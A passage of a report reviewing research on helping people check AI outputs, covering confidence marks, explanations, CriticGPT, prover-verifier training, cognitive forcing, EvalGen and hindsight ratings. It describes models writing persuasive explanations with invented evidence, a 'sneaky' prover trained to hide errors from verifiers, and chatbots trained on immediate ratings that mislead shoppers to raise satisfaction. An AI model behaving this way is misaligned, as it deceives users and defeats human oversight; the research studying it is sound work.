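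The marks worked by making people search again. Among those who had asked for the whole comparison in one search, 2 of the 19 people without marks made a useful follow-up search when the answer was right, and 2 did when it was wrong. With marks, 5 of 24 (21%) followed up when the answer was right and 15 of 31 (48%) when it was wrong. So the marks caused some unnecessary searches, but most of the follow-ups came after wrong answers.

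Probabilities may work better for measurements than for code because a measurement leaves little room for style. A model that is unsure whether to write 47 or 89 is probably unsure of the fact. But the researchers also made the marks accurate by giving the model the correct measurements for everything except the first search of the last task. As a result, errors and red marks nearly always appeared together, and a second search gave the right answer. The experiment is good evidence that people act on accurate warnings, but it doesn't show how accurate the warnings in a real product would be, or what users do when a false statement is marked green.

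A company that went by user ratings would have had no reason to add the marks, which more than doubled accuracy on the difficult task. People who used the tool without marks rated it 4.1 out of 5 on average for reliability and 4.2 for the experience. Both versions with marks scored slightly lower on each, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

### Explanations that also explain mistakes

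An explanation can make an answer easier to check by laying out its reasoning, but a model can also write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Eighty people each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims were hard to judge because they came from a game in which players try to fool one another.

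Each person belonged to one of five groups. One saw only the claims. Another also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a third saw a verdict and explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those paragraphs. The fourth saw the model's arguments for both sides, and the last saw the explanation together with the paragraphs. The table shows how often people's judgements matched the model's verdict, whether or not they had seen it:

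| What people saw | Matched when the verdict was right | Matched when it was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 10 points |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| Explanation | 87% | 65% | 22 points |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 44% | 29 points |
| Explanation and paragraphs | 87% | 57% | 30 points |

People got 74% of the claims right with explanations and 73% with paragraphs, and they took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations against 2.5 with paragraphs. But people who read explanations accepted nearly two-thirds of the model's mistakes, a problem that the overall accuracy figures don't show.

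They might have done slightly better by accepting every verdict, because the model was right about 78% of the claims. At the rates in the table, people who see 100 verdicts reject about ten right ones and only eight wrong ones. Having some ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones isn't enough to make a person's review worthwhile if the model is usually right and the person often rejects its right verdicts.

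If the rates stayed the same, explanations would produce more correct judgements than paragraphs whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. Today's models are more accurate, which favours explanations, at least where all mistakes are about equally bad. Where accepting a false claim is much worse than doubting a true one, the paragraphs look safer. The rates may have changed, though. In 41% of the cases where people in the explanation group correctly overruled the model, they did so because the explanation contradicted itself. The training experiment by Wen and colleagues removed this kind of inconsistency from a model's arguments without making its answers more accurate.

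Seeing both sides protected people from the model's mistakes but also made them doubt more of its correct verdicts. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. The model's argument against the claim gave his correct rank, fifth, while its argument for the claim included invented evidence that he was third. A reader who doesn't know baseball has little basis for judging except which side sounds better, and people said they often judged that way.

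The group that saw both the explanation and the paragraphs had something like the claim-and-passage pairs, because citations linked the two. They did no better than people who saw only the paragraphs, and took slightly longer. With 16 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The ten paragraphs for each claim also totaled nearly 1,900 words, far more than a pair with one short passage, and for almost a fifth of the claims they lacked some of the necessary evidence. Shorter and better-chosen passages might still help.

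### Critics that look for faults

A model can look for what is wrong with an answer instead of defending it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques of code. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function meant to open files only in a certain folder. The function checked whether the file's path began with the folder's name. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get round this check by giving another folder a name that begins the same way, which most users wouldn't think to test for.

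A critic trained on people's approval could simply learn to sound impressive, so the team gave its raters known bugs to look for. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described them, and then rated critiques of the altered code. They could easily see whether a critique had found the bug. In the team's automatic tests, critics trained without these planted bugs did much worse, probably because raters agreed less about critiques of unaltered code.

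CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than the contractors, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. When contractors started from its comments, they wrote more thorough reviews than they did alone. These reviews also contained more false or trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT's own. Contractors often deleted its comments but less often added new ones, so a bug that CriticGPT missed had a good chance of being left out of the final review.

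CriticGPT was tested on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where it found a problem, a reviewer who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. When a second contractor reviewed flawless-rated answers without critiques, the figure was 6%. The gap overstates CriticGPT's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers that it had criticised. If it had criticised a quarter of the answers, the confirmed problems would amount to 6% of all the answers, the same rate as without critiques, but people would have had to review only a quarter as many. CriticGPT would still be very useful for deciding which answers people should check.

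The study measured the quality of reviews, not how well reviewers could tell sound code from faulty code. It doesn't report how often contractors with a critique rejected sound code, and McAleese and colleagues say that the rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints was still quite high. Longer critiques catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms, and the researchers don't know which balance is best for training. They also warn that the code samples were short and don't represent the work of agents that edit many files.

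### Training answers to be checkable

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) changed the answers themselves in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Using grade-school maths problems, they found that training a model only to reach the right result made its solutions harder for people to check in a limited time. They then trained a model to write solutions that a smaller, weaker model could check.

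The training ran in rounds. The small model, called the verifier, first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model then wrote solutions in two roles, and in both it earned reward for solutions the verifier rated as correct. In the "helpful" role the solutions also had to be correct, and in the "sneaky" role they had to be incorrect. The verifier then trained on solutions from both roles, including incorrect ones it had rated as correct.

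An ideal verifier accepts every correct solution and rejects every incorrect one, which is a discrimination of 100 points. This experiment also differs from the one by Wen and colleagues because of its rewards. Their reading task rewarded arguments for being convincing, regardless of truth. In the helpful role, any correct solution earned more than any incorrect one, so the model couldn't make up for a wrong answer by being persuasive.

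As training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately, even though only the small model had checked solutions during training. But the helpful model solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

People judged helpful solutions more accurately by the end, but they may not have become better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, because more of the helpful solutions were correct by then. Someone who accepts every solution would go from 60% to 80% accuracy if the share of correct solutions rose by the same amount. People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, whose flaws had become subtler. The process that makes honest work easier to check can therefore also produce a model that is better at hiding mistakes, so a developer would have to be confident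 that the product stayed in its helpful role.

The method also requires knowing which solutions are correct. That is simple in grade-school maths, where each problem has a known answer, but a four-page summary of medical research has no answer key. A developer could have specialists check a sample of summaries in full, or could borrow from CriticGPT's training and plant errors in summaries that specialists had already approved. Planting errors takes less work, but a verifier trained on them might learn to catch the mistakes that people think of inserting and miss the ones that models make.

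## Interface trials: changing when and how users judge

Source links and critiques make an output easier to check, but they don't help a user who accepts it before looking at them. Other designs try to change when or how users judge, for example by delaying the answer, asking users what they want, or collecting ratings once the consequences are known.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review studies of people who use AI to get something done, and distinguish three things that an interface design could change. *Scepticism* is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. *Verification* is checking the answer against another source, though people can try this and still miss the error. *Reliance* is letting the answer affect a decision.

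A design can change one of these without the others. A warning might make the user doubt her medical summary, but she may still use it because she has no time to check. She might open a reference and not notice that it does not support the claim. Or she might reject the summary without finding any fault in it, which is a good result only if the summary was bad.

All 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and only two examine scepticism. So when reliance on wrong answers falls, we often can't tell whether people checked better or just became more suspicious of everything.

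In the review's evidence on warnings, descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better than general warnings, and helped people detect errors in three domains. In a randomised trial with medical students, the message that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how readily they took its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it, but false claims from AI influenced them as much as before.

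*Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), a study of people who used web search and chatbots, found no evidence that checking more extensively made them more likely to reach the right answer, particularly on the harder tasks.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Doctors sometimes use checklists or a "diagnostic time-out" to interrupt a quick judgement. Psychologists call such measures *cognitive forcing*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether cognitive forcing would stop people from following an AI's wrong suggestions.

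The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with one that was similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested what to replace, and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate in the photograph, so people could catch the error by checking the photograph themselves.

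Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a statement of the AI's confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs. They had to answer before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The table shows the results for the first choice, which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
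| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people still did much worse on these questions than people with no AI. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the trial doesn't show that answering first works better than a delay. On a stricter measure that also required the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance.

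Overall performance hardly changed. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point gain on those would by itself raise the overall score by just under five points. The overall figures therefore imply that people did slightly worse when the AI was right, making the right choice about 67% of the time instead of 72%.

On these figures, discrimination rose from about 8 to 19 points, because people rejected many more wrong suggestions and only a few more right ones. But forcing would produce more right choices only if the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. If following a wrong suggestion were three times as bad as rejecting a right one, the threshold would be about 92%. The same delay could therefore be sensible for a drug dose and a waste of time for a film recommendation, though these thresholds are rough because they depend on a small difference between averages.

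Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. Their evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised correct ingredient choices by 21 points among people high in this trait and by nearly as much, 17 points, among the rest. The gap is clearer on the stricter measure, where the first group improved from 2% to 11%, while the second group's change from 3% to 6% wasn't significant.

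### Friction and critical prompts

Blanchard and colleagues summarise a newer trial by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities with advice from a language model. The researchers tried keeping a disclaimer on the screen, highlighting uncertain words, and giving advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally didn't make people better at knowing when to rely on the advice. Some participants became more confident after relying on it badly.

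One possible reason is that general friction doesn't show people which answers are wrong, but someone who answers first and then disagrees with the AI has a specific reason to look again. A prompt that criticises a particular suggestion could also give them one. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) argues for using AI as a "provocateur" that would criticise people's work and might ask whether the task is worth doing.

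In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with 24 people who used AI to shortlist options from a spreadsheet. Half chose charities for grants and half chose films for a family evening. The AI suggested factors for ranking the options, and 12 participants also saw a short critique of each factor. One critique warned that a rule for finding children's charities might exclude grants that help children indirectly.

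The critiques gave some people useful ideas. One participant realised that box-office takings measure a film's popularity more than its quality, and that a new charity may have had no chance to build a record. But the critiques made no significant difference to the variety of the shortlists, the number of changes people made, or their overall scores for reflection and trust. With 12 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

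Answers to two questions suggest that the critiques may have reassured people. Participants who saw critiques were less likely to say they had considered whether the AI might be wrong (averaging 3.1 out of 5, against 4.1), and they agreed more that the system provided security. Users who see a critique may feel less need to question the AI themselves. The first result is weak, because the two questionnaires on reflection had 30 questions in total, and one or two would be expected to reach significance by chance. The second has a p-value of 0.003 and is harder to dismiss.

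The task also had no right answer, so the trial can't show whether critiques help people reject bad suggestions. People may also stop reading the critiques. One participant compared vague critiques to the warning text he was used to ignoring, and others said they would pay less attention when they were in a hurry. Drosos and colleagues therefore recommend making critiques specific and presenting them as part of the tool, so that they don't look like typical warnings.

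### A verification button

The Penn State trial in which a conversational manner raised trust in false information also tested a verification button. According to Digital Trends, 477 people used a simulated health assistant that gave some false information, including a claim that ginger could work better than chemotherapy. The button had almost no effect by itself. People who used it to check a claim against evidence trusted the chatbot much less and found the information less credible. When people were free to choose whether to check, exactly half did.

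Self-selection could explain some of the drop in trust, as in Ding and colleagues' experiment on citations, because people who doubted the ginger claim had more reason to press the button. A fair test would randomly assign some people to check and compare them with people assigned not to. The phrase "when given a free choice" suggests that other participants had no choice, but Digital Trends doesn't say whether the drop comes from such a comparison.

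If checking lowers trust in a false claim by one point and half of people check, offering the button should lower average trust by half a point. If average trust is unchanged among everyone offered the button, either the people who checked were already more doubtful, or the button raised trust among those who didn't press it by reassuring them. Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring trust before they offer the button.

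A fact-checking button that half of users ignore leaves that half with the false claim, however well the check works. They may also be the people who need it most. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that high trust in chatbots led some participants to accept answers without checking, although they had fact-checking tools. Others checked by asking the same chatbot again. Participants also agreed more often with a warm chatbot, specifically when it was wrong.

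A designer could show the evidence for every high-risk claim automatically, so users wouldn't have to doubt a claim and choose to check it before seeing the evidence. They would still have to read it.

### Helping users say what they want

Someone who hasn't decided what a good output would contain is likely to judge it by whatever she notices first. Writing down some criteria beforehand might prevent this. EvalGen, which Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) describe in *Who Validates the Validators?*, helps developers do it when they have too many outputs to read. It works as follows:

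1. A language model reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria in plain words, such as a maximum length. The developer can edit them, delete them or add her own. She can also choose to grade a few outputs before she sees any suggestions.
2. For each criterion, the language model writes several candidate checks. Each is either a short program or an instruction for another model to act as a grader.
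3. While the system writes and runs these checks, the developer marks outputs as good or bad.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that agrees best with her marks.
5. A report card shows how well the chosen checks match her marks, and she can then run them on all the outputs.

EvalGen scores agreement using two figures. *Coverage* is the share of bad outputs that the checks reject, and the *false failure rate* is the share of good outputs that they reject. Coverage minus the false failure rate equals discrimination.

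Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, a system that picks its criteria without human help. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones, while SPADE's nine checks caught 49%. Both systems also wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones, so the gap between the rejection rates for bad and good descriptions was 34 points with EvalGen and 10 with SPADE. But on 84 summaries of medical conversations, both systems caught only a third of the bad outputs.

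### Criteria that change

Nine practitioners then used EvalGen to check whether a model had correctly extracted the names of people and organisations from tweets. They found its suggestions a good start, but their ratings of how well the final checks matched their marks were mixed, averaging 3.8 out of 7. One reason was that they kept changing their minds about what they wanted.

Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of errors, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of them were. Another had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet contained only "#Nike", a question he hadn't thought of until he saw an example.

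People need criteria to grade outputs, but they need to see outputs to work out their criteria. The participants who graded some outputs first found this useful, and one who hadn't done so said the system should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

A user can get closer to her goal by changing her criteria. Suppose she asks for summaries of a medical treatment and requires them to cite real trials. She then notices that one summary mixes results from adults and children, so she adds a requirement to say which patients each trial studied. She had wanted that all along but hadn't put it into words.

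But criteria can also drift towards whatever the model tends to produce. If every summary she reads has a couple of invented references, she might decide that "mostly real" is good enough. More summaries would then pass without being any better. Fixed criteria prevent this and allow a fair comparison between this month's model and last month's. But they miss every fault she didn't foresee, and a developer who optimises for them has no reason to fix those faults.

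A reasonable compromise is to fix a few requirements that every output must meet, such as real references, and let the others change. One participant wanted something like this because he could tolerate failures on some criteria but not on others. Users should also regrade earlier outputs after any change to the criteria. Regrading will show if the old outputs score higher only because the new standard is looser.

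It isn't clear whether people's criteria would settle with more practice. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs, and a new model will produce different outputs. Their reasoning is plausible, but participants had at most 40 minutes, and no one followed them through months of real work.

### Rating advice after its consequences

A developer can also change when people rate an answer, without changing the answer. A customer who asks a shop's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution may be delighted to hear that a cheap model has it. If she rates the conversation then, she will rate a false answer as highly as a true one, but she will rate it lower if she is asked after she has taken the television home and found that it lacks 8K.

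Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call the first kind of rating *foresight*, because the user has to predict how things will turn out, and the chatbot can influence her prediction. The second kind is *hindsight*. It would be slow, and sometimes dangerous, to let real people suffer the consequences of bad advice just to collect ratings, so their method simulates the consequences:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy one of three products.
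2. A separate model predicts the result of that decision, such as whether the product has the required feature.
3. A simulated judge learns the result and then says which of two conversations was better.
4. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of advice that the judge prefers.

The prediction must not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. Then promising 8K resolution can't improve the predicted result, and the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes, even if the prediction is sometimes wrong.

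The team scored how well each customer actually did. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature scores −1. One who buys a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. For example, if she pays $500 when a suitable television was available for $400, she scores 0.8.

When training used immediate ratings, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose steadily while their true score fell below zero. With hindsight ratings, both rose. The team then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots, each based on an 8-billion-parameter model. People rated the advice once they had decided. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met their requirement and could return it. Finally, everyone gave a second rating.

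| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, and the small difference favours the chatbot that served people much worse. A company with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, Liang and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how satisfied people were and how well they had done.

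This is the best evidence among these trials that the timing of a rating matters, because the final comparison used real people and a known outcome. But all the feedback during training came from a language model, so the study doesn't show what would happen if real customers gave the hindsight ratings. Participants also chose from a few scripted questions and worked from an assigned requirement.

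A customer finds out at once whether a television has 8K resolution. Simulating the consequences of a medical summary would be much harder, since the simulator would need accurate information about whether the treatment works. If it made the same error as the chatbot, it would predict a good result and reward the mistake. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple query may not capture longer and more complicated chains of events.

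People judging in hindsight can also lack relevant information. In the trial, people who bought nothing received no further information. If the chatbot had wrongly told one of them that no suitable product existed, she wouldn't have known it was wrong.

### Separate ratings and follow-up questions

A single thumbs-up combines everything a person thinks about an answer. EvalGen treats an output with a thumbs-up as having met every criterion, but a thumbs-down doesn't show which criterion the output failed. Several of its users wanted to grade each criterion separately, and some found it hard to keep all the criteria in mind while giving one overall mark. Shankar and colleagues suggest letting users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each criterion.

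A chatbot could similarly ask users to rate accuracy and style separately. A developer could then reward clear writing without treating it as evidence of truth. But users who haven't checked the facts may rate accuracy by how accurate the answer sounds, so the accuracy rating would partly reflect style. Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators apparently confused the criteria even though their assessment forms separated them.

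Asking users whether they checked, and letting them answer "I don't know" when rating accuracy, would therefore help. Most people would probably choose "I don't know", so the developer would get far fewer accuracy ratings, but also fewer that only measure style. The people who check are likely to be unusual, so the developer would still need specialists to check a random sample.

Follow-up questions let users judge AI output with real hindsight. A coding assistant could ask after a month whether anyone had to repair the function, and a research tool could ask whether a reference turned out to be wrong. Such questions are probably better than asking about satisfaction again, because they are harder to answer from a general impression.

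But delayed ratings are also a proxy, since people can report only the errors they have discovered. Suppose one model makes 100 serious errors and users discover half of them, while another makes 200 and users discover a quarter. Each model receives 50 complaints. Training a model on these complaints could reduce them by making its errors less frequent or by making them take longer to find.

Delayed ratings also slow down training, and many users won't reply. After it withdrew the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but a company that wants to train a new model every few hours, as Cursor does, can't wait a month for each rating. Companies could still use immediate ratings to guide small changes, and occasionally collect delayed ones to check whether the two agree.

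### Whether users would accept these designs

The obvious objection is that people dislike friction. A company that makes its users wait or think may lose them to a competitor that doesn't. The trials' own measures suggest that the cost in satisfaction is modest:

| Measure | Usual version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues: would like to use it often, out of 5 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
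| Buçinca and colleagues: trust in its suggestions, out of 5 | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Buçinca and colleagues: found it complex, out of 5 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| Drosos and colleagues: median trust score | 5.04 | 5.29 |
| Liang and colleagues: rating straight after the decision, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |

Only the difference in complexity is statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. They base this largely on correlations showing that people who trusted and liked a system more did worse when it was wrong. These correlations could arise even if the designs were equally popular, because people who trust an AI more follow more of its mistakes.

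The objection still has some force. The results are compatible with the forcing designs reducing people's wish to use them by up to about 0.4 points, which could matter in a competitive market. People high in need for cognition liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less. Participants in these trials had also agreed to complete a task for pay, whereas an ordinary user can close the window.

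Friction would be easier to accept if users met it only where it was likely to help. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the strongest measures in the small share of cases where they would improve the decision most. This requires a system that can predict when it is likely to be wrong, or at least identify when a mistake would be serious. Several of the participants who chose charities and films said they would want to think harder about a grant than about a film.

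Asking for the rating later doesn't have to add any friction to the answer. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' trial liked both chatbots about equally at first, but strongly preferred the better one after they learned the result. A shop that pays for returns and wants its customers to come back has a commercial reason to use the later rating. That reason disappears when customers never find out that an answer was wrong, as with a subtly wrong summary.

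Companies may also have to pay for errors that their users happily accepted. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Courts have also penalised lawyers who submitted invented citations. Such penalties give organisations a reason to pay for checking, whether or not users enjoy it.
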